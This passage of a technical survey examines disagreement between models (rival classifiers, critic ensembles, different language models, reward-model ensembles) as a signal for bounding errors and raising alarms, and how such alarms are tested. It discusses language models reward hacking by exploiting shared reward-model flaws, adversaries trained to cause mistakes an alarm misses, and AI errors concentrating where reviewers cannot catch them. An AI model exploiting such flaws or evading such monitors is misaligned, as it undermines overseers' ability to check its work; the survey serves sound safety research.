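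The last term allows for chance variation in the samples used for measurement, which must be separate from those used to train the rival. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. An old example can shift the total by up to 2/n_old, because it affects both the error and the disagreement, while a new one can shift it by at most 1/n_new. Squaring the 2 gives the 4 in the formula.

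Suppose h is wrong on 5% of 10,000 old images, and the rival differs from h on 4% of them and on 30% of 10,000 new ones. The discrepancy is 26 percentage points. With δ = 0.01, the sampling term adds 3.4 points, so the error on new images is at most 34.4%.

The weak point is the assumption that the truth's discrepancy is no larger than the rival's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because they trained the rival to make h fail, while nobody chose the truth for that purpose. But checking the assumption requires labels for the new data, and the argument for it is weaker if an attacker chooses the new inputs to make h fail.

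The bound also depends on how flexible the rival is. A rival that could be any function would agree with h on every old input and differ on every new one, giving a useless bound of about 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of either the features h has learned or its final scores for each class.

On 11 image datasets, they compared the bound with earlier methods, which estimate the error without trying to bound it. The table has separate results for domain-adversarial training, which makes old and new data look alike to the network.

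| Method | Average gap between estimate and true error | True error within the estimate | Average gap, domain-adversarial | Within the estimate, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, an earlier method | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | 18% |
| Rival using h's features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Rival using h's final scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75% |

The rival's bounds are loose but rarely too optimistic, except in the lower right corner. Rosenfeld and Garg expected that failure. If a rival has a large discrepancy, checking whether it agrees with h distinguishes old data from new fairly well. Training that makes old and new data indistinguishable therefore also keeps the rival's discrepancy small, whether or not h is right. RACER's penalty for disagreement between critics carries a similar risk.

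Rosenfeld and Garg checked the assumption once they had labels for the new data. Excluding domain-adversarial training and the smallest test sets, they confirmed it with near certainty in 56% of cases when the rival used features and 26% when it used final scores. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

### When training misses the largest disagreement

Gradient training can't maximise a count of disagreements directly, because the count changes in jumps. Developers use a smooth loss instead and hope that minimising it produces the rival with the largest discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that with three or more classes the usual losses can fail to produce that rival, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible rival model.

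For example, suppose there are ten classes and two kinds of image, and kind A makes up 40% of the old data and 60% of the new. The best rival differs from h on all the A images and agrees on the rest, which gives a discrepancy of 20 points. But the rival that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss differs from h only on inputs whose ratio of old-data frequency to new-data frequency is below K/(2K − 2), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes this cut-off is 0.56, and the ratio for A is 0.67, so the trained rival agrees with h everywhere and its discrepancy is 0.

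If h is wrong on every A image and right on the others, its error rises from 40% to 60%, while the bound stays at 40% plus the sampling term. The correct cut-off is 1, but the formula gives 1 only when there are two classes. Another common loss has a cut-off of 1/(K − 1) for K classes, which for ten classes is 0.11, even further from 1.

Marchant and colleagues propose a new loss for the new data, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival assigns to h's answer. It mirrors −ln p, the standard loss for agreement on the old data, and doesn't depend on how the rival divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

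The proof that minimising the new loss always leads to the largest discrepancy contains a mistake. It assumes that if h's answer is the rival's top choice, the rival must give it a probability p above one half, which needn't be true with three or more classes. For the A images, the loss is smallest at p = 0.4. If the rival puts the other 0.6 on a single class, it disagrees with h, as it should. If it spreads the 0.6 evenly over nine classes, each gets less than 0.07 and h's answer still comes top. Both rivals have the same loss, so the guarantee holds only for two classes. One fix would be to count the rival as disagreeing whenever p is below one half, and to take its most likely other class as its answer.

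In practice, the new loss still works better. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset and classifier. Marchant and colleagues also let an attacker alter some of the new images to make the bound too low. The new loss found the largest discrepancy of three losses in 87.5% of cases without an attack, and in every case when the attacker altered half the images. A larger discrepancy makes the bound safer, but for small δ, the bounds from both the old loss and the new one still failed more often than δ allows.

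They also tested the new loss as an alarm for harmful changes in data, using records of heart patients at five levels of severity. They measured the AUC, the probability that a changed sample triggers a stronger alarm than an unchanged one. The new loss raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with only ten new patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies disagreement to policies. Its imitator learns to act like a demonstrator, for example a person handling the company's mail, in a world that never restarts after a mistake. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

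At each step, the imitator ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those ranked above it. With probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3% and α = 0.05, it keeps the first three, because 7 is more than 5% of 97 but 3 is less than 5% of 100. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

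Suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.8 to proceeding and 0.2 to inspecting, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator proceeds with probability 0.5, inspects with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.3. If both models instead assigned 1/7 to proceeding and 6/7 to inspecting, the imitator would never ask, so random choices don't cause false alarms.

This is safe because, as long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including the actions the demonstrator takes when asked, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking. If the first model in the example is the true one, the total probability of inspecting is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.2.

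These factors multiply over time. If the values of θ add up to at most 5 along every possible course of events, nothing can become more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. An accident with a one-in-a-million probability under the demonstrator would then have a probability of at most about one in 6,700. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume such a limit and bounds the probability, under the imitator, of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. They also prove that the probability of asking tends to zero.

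Both results require the true demonstrator to be on the original list. The list can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered, so it could contain every policy that a computer program can carry out in a reasonable time. Misleading observations could still remove the true demonstrator from the kept models, but a standard argument about Bayesian updating shows that the probability of this ever happening is at most α divided by the demonstrator's starting probability. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it makes the imitator ask more often.

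Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models. The imitator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, with about 12,300 client requests on average, the imitator asked for help about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

This method needs no simulator, so the bug in the mailbox simulator from the previous section wouldn't affect it. But it is only as safe as the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator opens malicious files, the imitator will too.

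### Upper and lower values in a zero-sum game

Two players with opposed goals can also have a provable measure of uncertainty. Suppose the exact payoffs of the inspection game are unknown, but every true payoff lies between its values in an upper table U and a lower table L. Both players are optimistic, so the cautious player chooses its best response according to U, and the threat-seeking player, which wants a low payoff, chooses its best response according to L.

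Take a pair of strategies in which each is a best response in this sense. No strategy of the cautious player can earn more than U's value for the pair, because the true payoffs are never above U. Likewise, the opponent can't push the payoff below L's value for the pair. The pair's exploitability, counted as the sum of the two players' possible gains, is therefore at most

(value of the pair under U) − (value of the pair under L).

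Suppose the company knows only that opening a malicious file is worth between −5 and −3. The cautious player then proceeds with probability 1/8 and the attacker attacks with probability 1/3. The pair's value is 1/3 under U and 1/4 under L, so the two players can gain at most 1/12 in total. If the true payoff is −4, they can gain exactly 1/12.

*Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) uses upper and lower estimates in games that pass through many states. As in Shapley's method, each table also includes estimates of future value. The upper and lower estimates move closer together as the players gather experience. Bai and Jin measure regret against an opponent who can exploit the agent's strategy at any step. They show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret after T steps is on the order of √T, so the average regret per step halves each time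 experience quadruples.

Learning this way can be harmful. If the company knows only that opening a malicious file is worth between −10 and 3, optimism makes the agent open every file and the attacker attack every time. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real mailbox, because the gap of 13 between the values shrinks only when the agent opens malicious files and observes the results.

UACER's bonuses for disagreement also make both sides optimistic, but the true value isn't guaranteed to lie within the critics' spread. The bonuses also shrink on a fixed schedule, even if the critics have learned nothing. The modified values in Pan and colleagues' method can't serve as upper and lower estimates either, because with a shared ensemble and equal weights these values would always cancel, even in a situation that neither side had encountered.

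### Do a threat-seeking and a cautious policy qualify?

All these guarantees hold only if the candidates fit the data and the truth is among them, or is at least no more damaging than the worst of them. If a method searches for disagreement instead of going through every candidate, the search must also succeed.

A cautious policy and its opponent usually don't meet the first requirement, because they aren't candidate answers to the same question. An adversary's steering, for example, isn't an attempt to drive well. Both policies can also rely on the same false assumption, as in the faulty mailbox simulator, and then their agreement proves no more than the thresholds' agreement on harmless test files.

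The second requirement separates a threat-seeking policy from the rivals in this section most clearly. Rejectron imposes a prohibitive penalty on its rival for contradicting h on a training example. An adversary in a driving simulator faces no penalty for steering differently from the driver on a road they have both seen thousands of times, so their disagreements aren't confined to unfamiliar situations. Constrained self-play comes closer to meeting the requirement, because it penalises the opponent for departing from recorded behaviour. But those records describe what the opponent does, so an opponent that fits them still doesn't provide a second opinion on what the cautious policy should do.

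As for the search, training an opponent can miss weaknesses that exist, as the first attack on KataGo missed the cyclic one.

A developer could come closer to these conditions by training a third policy, a rival that copies the cautious policy's actions in familiar situations and chooses different ones in new situations where possible. If an expert's choices depart from the cautious policy's by no more than the rival's do, Rosenfeld and Garg's formula would give an upper limit on how often the cautious policy departs from the expert in the new situations. Checking that condition would require asking the expert. The limit would also treat all mistakes equally, so opening a malicious file would count the same as making a needless inspection. It would apply only to the kind of situations in the sample, and the policy may face different ones as soon as it starts acting on its own.

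## How well does disagreement predict mistakes in practice?

No published study seems to have tested whether a cautious policy makes more mistakes where a threat-seeking policy disagrees with it. To test this, a developer could train both policies, record how far apart their actions or values are in each situation, and check whether the cautious policy makes more mistakes where the gap is wide. The existing evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from models that share a goal, such as several networks predicting the same event or several language models answering the same question.

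The closest design is Dual Actor-Critic, from *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023). It trains one policy on an optimistic estimate of future reward and another on a pessimistic estimate. Both aim for high reward, so neither is threat-seeking. The method adjusts the degree of optimism until the two policies differ by an amount the developer sets. The average gap between them could therefore be the same for an agent that has mastered its task and one that hasn't.

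### Near the training data and far from it

Robots that plan ahead often use a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. A developer can train several from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning of error. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* with five networks that predict the movements of a simulated running robot. When the robot behaved much as it had in the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. (It would be 1 if sorting the predictions by disagreement also sorted them by error, and 0 if the two were unrelated.) When the robot acted randomly, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and disagreement became worse at ranking errors as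 either moved away from the training data.

Disagreement can also miss errors in long predictions. To look 50 steps ahead, a world model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so errors build up. In models that work with joint positions and speeds, the predictions typically become erratic and disagreement grows with the error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of model that works from camera images and found that its predictions could drift back towards situations familiar from training. For example, a model trained mostly on dry roads might start with a car on ice and, after a few steps, predict that the car is on a dry road. The networks agree about dry roads, so disagreement shrinks while the prediction moves further from what would really happen. When the familiar situations had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward.

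In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the agent's world, which had stayed the same in both earlier studies. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, and three networks predict the result from camera images. Under familiar conditions, disagreement between the networks ranked the errors in the block's predicted position fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead. They then changed the physics partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became. "Surprise" is the gap between a prediction and the image that followed.

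| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions got much worse while the networks agreed more. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery runs. The shove could not change disagreement at first, because the networks had not yet received an observation of the displaced block. Two steps later they had, and disagreement fell to 0.74 of its normal level. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

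The networks receive three recent images, so they could in principle detect that the block is sliding. To test whether the networks use this information, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all trace of motion. On the slippery floor, the prediction error changed by less than 3%. The networks had trained in a world with one friction setting, where the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so tracking its motion would have helped them little in training. More networks trained on the same data would probably ignore the motion too. The faulty mailbox simulator had a similar problem, because every critic learned from the same wrong payoff.

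The experiment covers one task, and its three networks trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied. That model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain the failure. Training with varied friction would very likely fix this case, but the same problem could arise with something else that never varied in training. An adversary that pushes the block around might also teach the networks to track its motion, though the study didn't test this.

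### Asking a different language model

Networks that differ only in their starting weights tend to have the same gaps. Language models from different companies might have different ones.

A common way to check a language model's answer is self-consistency. The developer asks the same question several times and distrusts the answer if the replies vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare the model's replies with those of other models too. Write s for the average similarity in meaning between the model's own replies and c for the average similarity between its replies and the others'. Then

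inconsistency = 1 − s, disagreement = s − c, and total uncertainty = 1 − c.

If a model gives nearly the same reply each time (s = 0.95) but the other models reply differently (c = 0.40), its inconsistency is only 0.05 and its total uncertainty is 0.60. The total depends only on how far the model's replies are from the other models' replies, because s cancels out.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks, comparing two replies from each model with ten replies from a single model. They measured the AUC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Using all five models raised the AUC by 0.15 on questions that need facts from several documents and by 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers where a model was most consistent, the wrong ones, which self-consistency misses, had significantly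 more disagreement between models than the right ones.

The gains were smaller when a model used the score to decide which questions to skip. On the multi-document questions, accuracy after skipping the most doubtful fifth was 69.2% with the combined score and 66.2% with self-consistency alone. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was lower with the combined score, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%. For two larger commercial models on short factual questions, the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

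The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, just as two optimal mailbox policies can use different scanners. The study also used another language model to judge which answers were right, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the models being tested.

### When models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models from many companies pick the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for company,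 design and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity beyond chance rose with ability on both sets of questions.

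Some of this rise could come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes of better models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend, but faulty keys still might. Both studies predate the strongest current models.

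Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher figures for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise added. However, an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The outcome is the same for every model, so much of the correlation is built in. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between their errors is still

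0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86.

The high correlations therefore aren't evidence of shared blind spots. It would be more informative to correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, where two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

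p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept a given false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In tests on 15 models, pairing different model families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

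Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no pair's errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 1/8 of questions. But if either one or all three are wrong on every question, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three are wrong on 1/4. If either none or two are wrong, again with equally likely combinations, all three are never wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. A program marked the answers, and a fault in the program or the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so some of the excess may not be real shared mistakes.

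Disagreement among models can reveal most of a majority vote's mistakes even when the models' errors are too similar for the vote to be useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of the 15.7% that the vote got wrong. Flagging every question on which any model dissented would therefore have caught about 90% of the vote's mistakes, though it would also have flagged many questions that the vote got right.

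Choosing models for their differences can make their disagreement more useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable groups not selected for diversity. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, including 0.9 fewer per 100 questions on one general test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones. They left 5.5 more unanswered, which is what a developer would want from an alarm when a question is hard.

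### Why ensemble members need separate training

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure can make an ensemble's spread misleading. A critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus an estimate of the value of what comes next. Many algorithms compute one pessimistic target, such as the critics' mean minus their standard deviation, and train every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that sharing a pessimistic target can produce optimistic value estimates.

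Suppose an action's value estimate depends on two independent uncertain quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the network gives them weights of 1 and −2. Negative weights can arise from the way a network generalises between situations. If each critic learns from its own targets, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and the algorithm subtracts that amount. With a shared target, the algorithm calculates each penalty before applying the weights, so the total penalty is 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting −1 gives the uncertain action a bonus of 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated a simple learning problem 1,000 times with randomly generated data, and such bonuses appeared in 221 of the simulations.

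Their remedy, MSG, trains each critic as a separate network with its own targets and subtracts the standard deviation only when the policy uses the critics' estimates. It did much better than earlier methods on hard maze tasks where the agent learns from a fixed set of records. They also tried ensembles that need less compute because their members share some weights, as do the ten heads Pan and colleagues gave each driver. These ensembles did about as well on easy tasks but failed on the hard ones.

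Training several networks separately becomes expensive when they are very large, and comparing them may also reveal less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement tends to shrink as networks grow, and suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. An average of 100 independent estimates has a standard deviation one tenth as large as a single estimate's. Two large networks could therefore agree closely in an unfamiliar situation because each has averaged out its own variation, even though any error common to all the parts remains. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid the cost by using models that other companies have already trained, but the developer can't control what those models have in common.

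### Training a policy against the signal

The language model studies above measured disagreement on questions that weren't chosen to make it fail, but training can favour answers that do make it fail. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model trained to get high scores may learn to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking). One defence is to use several reward models and trust an answer only if they all score it highly.

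Suppose five reward models each overrate 1% of possible answers, independently. All five then overrate only one answer in ten billion. But if they also share a flaw that makes them overrate one answer in 10,000, that flaw accounts for nearly all the answers that all five overrate. A policy trained to get high scores from all five will tend to produce those answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that did equally well on ordinary test data gave very different scores once a language model had trained against one of them. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But some kinds of hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

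*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to find disagreement between reward models. This adversary earns a reward for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The developer then adds these answers to the first reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. The adversary found weaknesses even in a reward model with 340 billion weights, and language models could train for longer against the retrained reward models before they started reward hacking.

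An adversary trained to find inputs where two reward models differ is the closest thing to a threat-seeking policy that makes disagreement useful. The relevant disagreement is between the reward models, which both estimate the same quantity. The adversary can't earn a reward for an answer that both models overrate, so its training doesn't target flaws they share.

People who check the work of AI systems face a similar problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI systems are trained to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems' errors to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the systems share weights and training data. They offer arguments rather than measurements.

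### How to test an alarm before relying on it

A developer should first check that the models can detect the kind of change the alarm is meant to catch. Khan and Šiljak's test with copied images is one easy way to do this. If removing all information about motion leaves the predictions unchanged, disagreement between those predictions can't show that objects have started to move differently.

The alarm also needs to be tested on kinds of change that were not used to design it. Vakalis combined the disagreement signal with a measure of distance from the training data. The combined score ranked errors slightly better for the type of world model used to develop it, but slightly worse for two other types. Similarly, Gorbett and colleagues' detector for false agreement had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar datasets and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. For a robot, the tests should include changes in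 physics as well as in appearance, because in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, an alarm tested only with altered lighting would have looked sensitive to change.

Disagreement should be tested alongside simpler predictors of error. When Khan and Šiljak pooled predictions made different numbers of steps ahead, the number of steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did, because both error and disagreement grow with the number of steps. Comparing only predictions made the same number of steps ahead removes this effect.

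Some shared errors can be detected without labels, which are often scarce in deployment. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In the researchers' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone exposed at least 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that their agreement is reliable.

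A signal can rank situations correctly by risk without showing how many of them will go wrong. That requires calibration: when a calibrated alarm reports a 10% chance of a mistake, a mistake follows about 10% of the time. A threshold that suits one set of conditions can also fail in another, as it did on the slippery floor. Changes to training can require a new threshold too. For example, adding the penalty that Wu and colleagues use to pull critics together would lower the spread everywhere.

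When mistakes are rare, the burden of false alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching mistakes. Suppose the mailbox agent would mishandle 100 of 10,000 files, and the alarm catches 80 of these but also goes off for 5% of the other 9,900. A person then has to check 575 files, only 14% of which the agent would mishandle. If the person is always right, the alarm is worth using only if a mistake is more than 575/80, or about 7, times as bad as having to check a file. If mistakes are ten times rarer and the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, a mistake has to be more than 63 times as bad.

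The person may also be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for this with a rule that the agent should ask only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The cases where the agent is least certain are therefore not always the best ones to hand over, because the expert may do no better on them. The paper adds that a warning has to come while recovery is still possible. Surprise did much better than disagreement on the slippery floor, but the robot could measure surprise only after acting. That may be soon enough for a robot that can slow down after one bad push, but not for an agent that has just opened a malicious file.

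A small test can make an alarm look better than it is. If the alarm catches all 20 mistakes in a test, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. If the policy will face attackers, a test on ordinary changes isn't enough. The developer can also freeze the policy and its alarm together, then train a new threat-seeking policy that is rewarded only for causing mistakes that don't set off the alarm. Any such mistakes are real gaps in the alarm. As with any trained attacker, finding none would be only weak evidence that the alarm has no gaps.
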